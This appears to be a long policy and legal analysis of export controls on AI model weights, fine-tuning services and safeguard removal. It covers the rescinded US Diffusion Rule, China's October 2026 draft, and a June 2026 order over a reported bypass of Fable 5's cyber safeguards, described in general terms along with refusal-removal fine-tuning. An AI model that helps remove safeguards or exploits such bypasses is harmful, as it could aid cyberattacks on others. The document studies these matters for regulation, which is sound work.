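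K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3 and scored 81% on Moonshot's test, up from K3's 33%, which is a very large rise for three months. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also open-weight, scored higher still at 85.7%. These scores are not comparable with the institutes' figures. Moonshot's test is probably easier than ExploitBench, since K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test but never gained full control on ExploitBench. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Still, a customer whom American companies refused in July had a much better substitute by November.

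The premise that refused customers have no ready substitute is therefore true only for a while, at least for hacking. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A few months could help a good deal, but only if defenders use them. The study covered only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other dangers. In biology, the gap could even widen if developers of open-weight models filtered their training data as O'Brien and colleagues did.

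### Where a supplier stands in the way

When a model is closed and its provider doesn't sell fine-tuning, the provider can clearly prevent users from removing the safeguards. Customers can try to trick the model, but they can't change it or its classifiers. A provider that sells fine-tuning can still restrict removal, but less reliably. Some customers will weaken the model's refusals despite the provider's screening, and the provider then has to notice and cut them off.

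Once a model has been downloaded, nobody is in a position to stop the user from removing its safeguards. The user can remove the refusals cheaply or download a copy from someone who has already removed them. Requiring American consultants to get a licence would inconvenience customers who want expert help, but few customers need that help.

The largest open-weight models fall in between, because many users reach them through a hosting company. That company could refuse to serve a model without safeguards, but any other company with enough chips can offer the same weights, including one in a country that doesn't require hosts to refuse. The customer could also rent machines and run the model itself, in which case the supplier provides only computing power and may not know which model is running.

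A control on safeguard removal would therefore mainly affect closed American models, and customers who want the newest of those models without safeguards and won't accept an open-weight model that is some months behind.

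## What controls on model weights leave out

The United States and China have each drafted an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, but neither included safeguards in its definition of a controlled model. The American drafters considered fine-tuning in some detail, but their rule still would not have covered a change that removes safeguards.

### The American entry for weights

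In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). BIS was worried about what models could do, and it used the number of training operations as a rough proxy because models trained with more operations tend to perform better. It promised to consider better measures if any appeared.

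BIS noted that developers build in protections against helping with weapons and cyberattacks, and that these are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. It treated this as a reason to keep weights from leaving the country, but did not mention safeguards in the entry. Two models with equally large training were the same item, regardless of how many dangerous requests each refused.

An exporter needed a licence to send such weights anywhere abroad. A standing exception let companies based in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, receive them without a licence if they met security conditions. For companies based anywhere else, officials would presume that a licence should be refused. BIS justified this strictness on the grounds that weights are easy to copy, so stolen ones are hard to stop from spreading around the world.

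The technical notes include a method for counting operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters on D tokens. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, 4N. Training therefore takes 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

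Fine-tuning counts towards the total. If a developer used 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations in main training and another 2 × 10²⁴ in fine-tuning, the model would cross the threshold. But the count would be the same whatever the fine-tuning taught the model.

BIS adjusted its count of training operations for models trained on another model's answers, but not for models that had lost their refusals. A small model trained on the answers of a much larger one picks up abilities that its own training would not have given it. So if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it too. A small model trained with 10²⁴ operations on the answers of a closed model trained with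 2 × 10²⁶ would therefore have been controlled.

### Open-weight models and their descendants

Entry 4E091 did not cover published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that, for now, the benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks. It mentioned benefits to small companies building translation software and to independent researchers testing models for dangers.

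The exclusion also exempted some closed models. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. A closed model therefore needed no licence if it was trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt. The threshold could rise as open-weight models improved, but BIS did not want it to fall when training became more efficient. Because any open-weight model counted, a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing a strong one.

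This baseline compared models on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which can hide a large difference in one dangerous skill. In July 2026, for instance, Kimi K3 was far worse than the leading closed models at exploiting browser flaws. If K3 had matched one of them on the general benchmarks, the baseline could have freed the closed model's weights for export even though the closed model was much better at hacking.

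Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the result private has made a new set of unpublished weights. The entry left most such models uncontrolled, covering them only if the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference number, whichever was higher. That reference number seems to be the rising baseline, in which case the allowance would have grown with it. These figures are from the entry itself. BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵, and some summaries give 10²⁵ or 10%, but the 10% in the rule is from the provision on generated data.

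BIS was stricter about fine-tuning for foreign-made models. The rule extended to weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American controls. Under a note to the rule, such a model remained covered after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save space). Without the note, a company in the Gulf might have trained a controlled model on American chips, fine-tuned it briefly on Chinese ones and argued that the result was a new product outside American law.

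### Why a compute threshold misses safeguard removal

Take an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, the size that Lermen and colleagues worked on, and fine-tune it on 10 million tokens. The count is:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

Training this model on 10 million tokens takes about one six-millionth of the limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Reaching the limit would take about 60 trillion tokens. An advanced chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do the arithmetic for 10 million tokens in about three hours, although in practice the model is too large for one chip and the user would have to split the work among several.

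Editing a model's weights directly, without further training, arguably adds nothing to a count of training operations. The same is true of turning off a classifier that sits outside the model, which is how Anthropic made Mythos 5 out of Fable 5.

If BIS had lowered the limit to 10¹⁸ operations, the rule would have caught both a bank that tunes a model on 10 million tokens of its own paperwork and someone who removes the same model's refusals, because both do exactly the same amount of arithmetic. The number of operations gives some indication of how much a model could have learned, but almost nothing about what it learned can be inferred from it.

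The compute limit works poorly even when someone teaches a model new and dangerous material. In their heaviest attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of the biology that its developers had left out. By the same formula, this took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one two-millionth of the limit.

The rule would still have protected the safeguards of closed models indirectly, by keeping the weights away from foreign customers who might remove the refusals. But it put no new limits on what the provider could do for those customers, or on access through applications or programming interfaces. BIS wanted foreigners to keep using the most advanced models over the internet. An American company could have offered a hosted version without safeguards to a customer who was not otherwise barred, since the weights would have stayed where they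 were.

### Conditions for data centres abroad

BIS came closer to regulating customization in its conditions for foreign data centres. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archived copy of the regulatory text, lists the many requirements that approved operators had to meet to import large numbers of advanced chips. They could fine-tune a controlled model only if this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, the limit is again 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than removing safeguards would have required.

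Two other conditions are more promising. Operators had to log and monitor the use of fine-tuning mechanisms, and they had to make sure that nobody used the controlled items for a range of prohibited purposes, including human rights abuses and the repression of democracy through censorship or unlawful surveillance. The second condition would have covered an interior ministry that rented the chips to train a model not to discuss a banned party, even though the ministry was adding refusals. BIS did not need to define which values a model should have, because the condition depended on how the items were used. But it would have been hard to enforce. A log can show that a customer fine-tuned a model on a certain day, but someone still has to read the training examples and work out what they were for.

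None of this was tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, and BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. Neither objection had much to do with how the entry defined a model. The Diffusion Rule is therefore a useful example of drafting, but it provides no evidence about whether a licence requirement for weights works.

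### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The notice, reproduced in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), groups them under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The threshold for large models resembles the American one, but a model can cross it in more ways. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, a model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the restriction would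 cover it because of its ranking if its weights were not already public.

The draft also has a test based on training data. A model that provides a service after training on what Chinese law calls "important data" would be restricted, and one trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, could not be exported at all. This test applies to what went into a model, much like the control Khlaaf and colleagues suggested for military surveillance data. It also does not depend on what the model refuses to do.

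The draft sets performance thresholds for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent would be restricted if it can handle at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more. It would also be restricted if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with specified rates of accuracy and success. Fine-tuning could push an agent over one of these thresholds by making it better at choosing tools, but it could also remove all of the agent's refusals without bringing it closer to any threshold.

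The provisions on hacking are the closest to the subject of safeguards. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the ministry wants to ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Technology for using AI to find vulnerabilities would be restricted, so companies could still export it with a licence. The ministry's spokesperson said that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it.

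Suppose a Chinese company develops a private method for fine-tuning models to write malware that keeps changing form to avoid detection. Selling this method abroad might well count as exporting banned technology. The ministry would not have to show that the customer's model had once refused to write malware, because the item is defined by what the technology produces. This definition avoids the difficulty of measuring a change in refusals, but it would not cover a general-purpose change that makes a model comply with every request, unless officials were willing to call that a malware technology.

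No item described by the ministry's spokesperson or by 南风窗 depends on fine-tuning itself or on a model's safeguards. The public had until 15 November to comment, and no final list is known to have been published since.

#### Know-how, hosted access and open releases

The catalogue covers technology, so it can apply to knowledge as well as files. Until the revised version takes effect, companies have to register before they export a listed technology. Exporting includes selling intellectual property to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and letting the technology's Chinese owner come under foreign control. 南风窗 connects this concern with Manus, a Chinese agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be bought by Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026.

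Expert help with fine-tuning is harder to classify. The ministry explains in the draft's solar power section that companies often export technology when they install, adjust or upgrade a production line for a foreign customer, and that this work needs a licence. It gives no equivalent explanation for engineers who install or adjust an AI model. A Chinese consultancy that helped a foreign client remove a model's refusals would probably need a licence only if its methods matched a listed technology.

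The treatment of hosted models depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through a programming interface, an app or a website. The controls would also exclude lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device. But a Chinese company would need a licence to install the full model on a foreign customer's servers. If it installed the model in a cloud it ran abroad, where the risk is easier to control, it could use an automatic licence, which the ministry grants almost as soon as the company applies.

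ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model above the control's parameter threshold. Baidu could apparently let a foreign customer use it over the internet with its filters switched off, without needing a licence for the model. It would need a licence to install the same model on that customer's premises, even with the filters on. Installing the model does carry an added risk, because a customer who holds the weights can change them later. But the control would apply before the customer had changed anything, and it would not cover the customer who was already using an unfiltered model over the internet.

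Open releases face the lightest controls. China would exempt technology that is already public, and 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, so the government would at least know that a release was coming. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American developer could have published weights without a licence. In both countries, a developer would therefore find it easier to release a model's weights to the whole world than to give them to one foreign hospital.

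### What counts as published

The American half of that paradox comes from the published exclusion, which is much older than AI models. Software or technology counts as published under section 734.7 of the EAR when someone posts it on a public website, sells it to any subscriber who wants it, puts it in a public library or hands it out at an open conference. It also counts when an author sends it to a journal's editors or reviewers, intending it to become public if they accept it.

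Because the EAR's controls exclude published material, they do not cover an open-weight model's published files. An American company can email these files to a client abroad without checking the client against BIS's end-use rules for exports of controlled items, although other laws, including sanctions, may still apply. Some developers attach conditions to their "open" models. Limits on how the weights are used probably don't affect the exclusion, but a ban on sharing them would make it doubtful, since material must be free of limits on redistribution to count as published.

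The exclusion covers what someone has published, but not automatically what others make from it. If the Californian consultancy downloads an open-weight model, trains away its refusals and sends the result privately to its client, the new weights are unpublished and BIS has jurisdiction over them. Now that the Diffusion Rule is gone, their size does not put them on the control list, so the consultancy could usually send them without a licence. It would need one if an end-use rule applied, for instance because the client was a military intelligence agency. If the consultancy instead posted the modified weights on a public website, the exclusion would generally cover them.

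The same distinction applies to removal tools. The regulations don't cover a script on a public code-sharing site, a downloadable set of training examples or a paper explaining the method, but they do cover a script that an engineer writes for one client and keeps secret. A control on tools could therefore restrict private trade in them, but a seller could avoid it by publishing the tool, and few buyers need a private tool when public ones work so well.

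BIS can narrow the exclusion, and already has for files that a machine can use directly to make the frame of a gun, even if somebody has posted them online. A government that wanted to control published weights without safeguards could cite this precedent, because a machine can use those weights directly too. But people can still copy gun files from foreign websites, and they could do the same with weights. The encryption exception is the most relevant to AI, because Americans fought over it in court.

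### Encryption and the question of speech

In the early 1990s, the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. The following year, President Clinton moved control of most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept the licence requirement for source code in electronic form.

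The Commerce Department's rules also required Americans to get a licence before giving foreigners technical assistance, including training, with the intent of helping them make controlled encryption products abroad. Teaching a class on cryptography did not by itself show that intent. The licence requirement is a closer precedent for a control on fine-tuning services than anything in the Diffusion Rule, because it applied to the expert's work even when no controlled software crossed the border.

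In May 1999, a federal appeals panel in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to each other, so requiring a licence meant making them get the government's permission to speak. American courts accept such requirements only with strict safeguards for the speaker, but the encryption rules gave officials very wide discretion, set no firm deadline for some decisions and did not let a refused applicant go to court. The full court withdrew the opinion a few months later to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the ruling never became a binding precedent.

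Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but would need one to export the programs in electronic form. In April 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees free speech, protects source code. But the judges added that the government may regulate code because of what it does when a computer runs it, if the government's interest is strong enough. They sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met this standard.

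By then, the rules had changed. From January 2000, people could post encryption source code online as long as they notified the government. Strong encryption was already available from foreign suppliers, and American companies had complained for years about losing sales to them.

Model weights are much less like speech than Bernstein's program was. A programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody can read 70 billion numbers that way. The panel in Bernstein's case deliberately limited its ruling to source code and left aside the machine-readable form of a program, which weights resemble more closely. On this view, weights are a working device, and requiring a licence to export them raises no more of a free-speech problem than requiring one to export a chip.

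Limiting the distribution of model weights arguably affects speech, even if the weights themselves are not speech. Researchers publish weights to share their results, and other researchers study them to learn how models work. People also use models to write and to find information. No court has settled the matter.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that legislators should include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing weights, without waiting to find out whether weights are speech. Narrow criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court are the obvious protections to start with, because the judges in Bernstein's case looked for them. They would help a licensing system survive if a court later decided that weights are speech, and they would be useful to exporters even if it did not.

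An official worried about bioweapons might reply that these protections create risks. If a missed government deadline allows the developer to publish, nobody can take the weights back afterward. A court hearing an appeal would also need to see evidence about dangerous abilities that the government would rather keep secret. And if weights are only a device, Congress would be accepting these risks to satisfy a constitutional rule that doesn't apply. This objection is strongest against automatic approval after a missed deadline and much weaker against clear criteria, which a developer needs in order to know whether to apply.

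For customization, the answer may depend on what the supplier provides. A removal script is source code, and a set of training examples is ordinary text. Both are closer to Bernstein's program than weights are, so a control on publishing them would face the strongest constitutional objection. It would also achieve the least, because many copies are already public. Switching off a classifier for a paying customer looks more like providing a service than publishing an idea, so a licence requirement for it should be easier to defend.

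Private expert help is speech, since consultants do little except talk. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to give training and expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The Court stressed that people could still say what they liked independently of those groups. Under that reasoning, a licence requirement for helping particular foreign clients remove safeguards would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one for explaining the method publicly.

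## The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and whether access is an export

The American and Chinese controls on weights did not depend on a model's safeguards. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models because officials believed that users could get around the safeguards on one of them. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic strengthened those safeguards. The department also assumed that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it, although American officials had long said that this was not true of other software.

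### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was for the general public. Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show such models to the government before release. Government testers had already tried to break Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

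Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the method only in general terms. The researchers worded their requests so that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the finding, and later told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that Fable's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

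Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports differing accounts of Friday 12 June from the two sides. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

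The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once because it was an is-informed letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination, or transferring it to any "foreign person" wherever located, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). For individuals, that term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

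Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of its users as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable, but Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable in place. A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

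### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side publicly. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated the bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly issued the control after Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials gave a more alarming account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. If so, anyone with a Fable subscription could have had the product that Anthropic was reserving for vetted defenders.

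Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, says that the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also says that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

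After two more weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that the weaker models Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

The NSA's finding and Anthropic's could both be correct, because Anthropic's classifiers block more than harmful requests. They block plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to search code for vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers make. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who gets one of these probably harmless requests past the classifiers has bypassed a safeguard but gained little. Anthropic says that the bypasses of Fable reported by the end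 of June were of this minor kind, and that nobody had found a universal one, meaning a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic's account is easier to check because it names the tasks and the models. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge. In the published accounts, officials name no task that only Fable with its safeguards bypassed could perform. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers chose to report, and a more determined attacker might have taken the same method further.

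Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the repaired ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting them fairly, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards that prompted the order, though they may have formed it only after the order was issued.

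### What the repair changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

This figure is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If the classifier blocks exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, Anthropic's monitoring could detect so many attempts from one account, and the company says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% also refers to a single technique, so it doesn't measure how well the model would resist others.

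Anthropic expects the new classifier to flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how much more often. Many users had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

According to the 30 June letter, as reported by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic also agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so. Anthropic separately offered government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards.

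No source reports a change to the model's weights between 12 June and 30 June, so a list-based control on weights would have treated the model the same on both dates. Commerce instead acted on the premise that safeguards affect how dangerous a model is to supply, which is the first premise of the case for controlling customization.

It did so without publishing a standard. The 12 June letter did not describe the weakness. The 26 June letter said that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, but did not explain what made them appropriate. Another developer cannot tell from this episode whether blocking 95% of attempts would have been enough, or how many harmless requests it should accept blocking. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justifies a recall, no leading developer could release anything,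 because every current safeguard has such weaknesses.

Commerce still gave no standard when it lifted the order, though it had spent two weeks studying the safeguards by then. An official might answer that the government can't wait for a standard when it believes a cyberweapon is on sale, but that is a reasonable defence only of the first few days.

Commerce's treatment of Mythos is even harder to explain as a response to the bypass. Amazon's report concerned Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had given Mythos fewer of them and kept it for trusted partners. Commerce restricted Mythos anyway, then let named organizations use it again before Fable returned. In effect, Commerce considered who would use Mythos and how well Fable's safeguards worked. A permanent rule could do the same by requiring approved users for a version with reduced safeguards and a safety test for the public version.

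But the 30 June letter ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic still consults the government as it extends Mythos to more partners at home and abroad. The difference between the two products is again a matter of company policy.

### A scale for the severity of a bypass

Anthropic acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

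| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Even experts could work much faster |
| Breadth | The method works for a narrow target | The same method works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The method works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes specialist knowledge | The method is widely known and available online |

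On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score very low on capability gain and low on breadth. But asking a model to fix the flaws in some code takes little skill, so the bypass might score high on ease. The June proposal doesn't specify how to combine the four scores, and adding them could give absurd results. If each criterion ran from 0 to 3, a well-known trick that anyone can use but that reveals nothing useful would score 6 (0 + 0 + 3 + 3), the same as a secret, difficult method that helps experts attack many kinds of system (3 + 3 + 0 + 0). A legal test would have to make capability gain a threshold, so that the other criteria counted only when a bypass gave an attacker something new.

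That threshold would suit export law, which already lets BIS consider whether foreigners can get something comparable elsewhere. The other problems are more serious. A score can change without any change to the model. Capability gain falls when a competitor releases a better model, and discoverability jumps when somebody posts the method on a forum. An exporter needs to know before a sale whether it needs a licence, and a forum post could change that requirement overnight.

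The scale also rates one bypass at a time. A model might have no severe bypass on record because its safeguards are excellent or because hardly anyone has tested them, and a rule based on known bypasses would reward a developer for not looking for them. The scale would not have settled the argument in June, because the government and Anthropic disagreed about what the bypass made possible and so would have given it different scores for capability gain.

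The scale would work better as the trigger for a duty to report a bypass or fix it by a deadline. Anthropic intends to do something similar, and to start deploying preliminary fixes for a bypass in the most severe class as soon as it confirms its severity.

The first two criteria might be more useful for customization than for the bypasses they were written for. If fine-tuning removes all of a model's refusals, the user no longer needs special prompting, and the change affects every kind of request. How much this matters depends on what the model can do that freely available ones can't. A provider could measure that once, before giving the customer access to the tuned model. The religious affairs ministry's tuned model, which had become slightly more willing to discuss nerve agents, would probably score low, since the ministry could get as much information from models that anyone can download.

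### The provisions behind the letter

The legal arguments about the order also bear on fine-tuning. A software company in Toronto might upload examples to an American provider's fine-tuning service. The provider would train the model on its servers in Virginia, keep the new weights there and let the company use them over the internet, so the company would have changed the model without ever receiving it.

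Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports an export control expert's view that the department had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

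The second provision does not depend on a control list, so it didn't matter that the government had already abandoned 4E091, the entry for weights. But the provision concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly compares the order with the letters BIS regularly sends to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, which concern dealings with specific parties in China.

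A ban on Chinese customers alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account with a false name and an address in Toronto. This gives the government an argument for the wider scope, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold online.

Section 744.22 would normally require nothing in the Toronto company's case, because Canada is not one of its target countries and the provider has no reason to think that military intelligence is involved. BIS could still send the provider a letter, as it did to Anthropic, and its power to do so would not depend on fine-tuning.

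### Whether using a model releases it

An export licence requirement applies to hosted model access only if that access is an export. It could qualify either as a transmission out of the country or as a deemed export to a foreign person inside it.

The Harvard Law Review essay finds both routes doubtful for an ordinary user. BIS explained in 2016 that a person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received the technology in it, and that "potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Someone who asks Fable a question learns no more about the model's weights than a loan applicant learns about a bank's accounting software from its decision.

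The exclusion of object code from deemed exports supports the same conclusion, because it applies even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. It would be odd if using a program on somebody else's server counted as a release when having a copy did not.

Weights resemble object code in that people can't read them, but the rescinded entry 4E091 classed them as technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) regards them as the part of a model that export controls fit best. If that is right, Anthropic could not let a foreign employee handle controlled weights in San Francisco without a licence. This is a strong argument for applying the order to a few of Anthropic's engineers, but it doesn't justify cutting off the public.

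In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that a provider does not export software by letting customers use it in the cloud, as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, and Mayer Brown noted at the end of June that they were still on BIS's website.

The letter left some doubt about whether it covered remote use. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, the letter defined the restricted act as the "sending or taking of the model" out of the country by any means. Read literally, that could mean only the weights. But Commerce's later conduct suggests that the order also covered remote use. When Commerce eased the order, it exempted American organizations' foreign employees, who would be using Mythos as a hosted model and would have needed no exemption if the order restricted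 only the weights.

The government's best reply is probably distillation. A foreign laboratory that collects enough of a model's answers may eventually get much of what it would have gotten from the weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The argument is stronger for millions of systematic queries than for a lawyer who uses Fable to check a contract. The object code rule also suggests that access isn't an export merely because laborious reconstruction is possible.

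The Toronto company's position is much the same. It sends its examples into the United States, the new weights stay in Virginia, and only answers come back. Under the three cloud opinions, the provider has exported nothing, even if the company used the service to train away every refusal. The company knows more than an ordinary user, because it chose the examples and can observe their effect, but that knowledge is about its own data. It still hasn't seen the model's weights or source code. If the provider lets it download the tuned weights, that is an export, and the provider would need a licence if an end-use rule applied or a letter had required one.

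### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests a way around the problem of release. The EAR define technology broadly, as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model produces instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions may themselves be controlled technology, and a provider that sends them to a foreign user has clearly released them.

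On this theory, safeguards matter legally because a provider may be exporting without a licence each time its classifiers fail to stop a controlled answer. Commerce could then defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by arguing that Fable's safeguards were too weak to stop such answers. The two sides disputed whether the safeguards were that weak.

But the theory doesn't match what Commerce wrote. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter restricted the models themselves. The letter did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items those answers might help someone develop. A ban on future answers also looks like a control on potential access, and BIS had said that potential access was not a release.

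Under this theory, fine-tuning the Toronto company's model would still not be an export, but sending the first answer containing controlled information to Toronto would be. The provider could not safely rely on its tests of the original model, because the customer had changed how the model responded. It would have to test the tuned version, keep its external classifiers running, or risk penalties. But the theory covers only information tied to items that are already controlled, so it could apply to a model that no longer refused questions about missile guidance, but not to one that an interior ministry had tuned to praise its election results.

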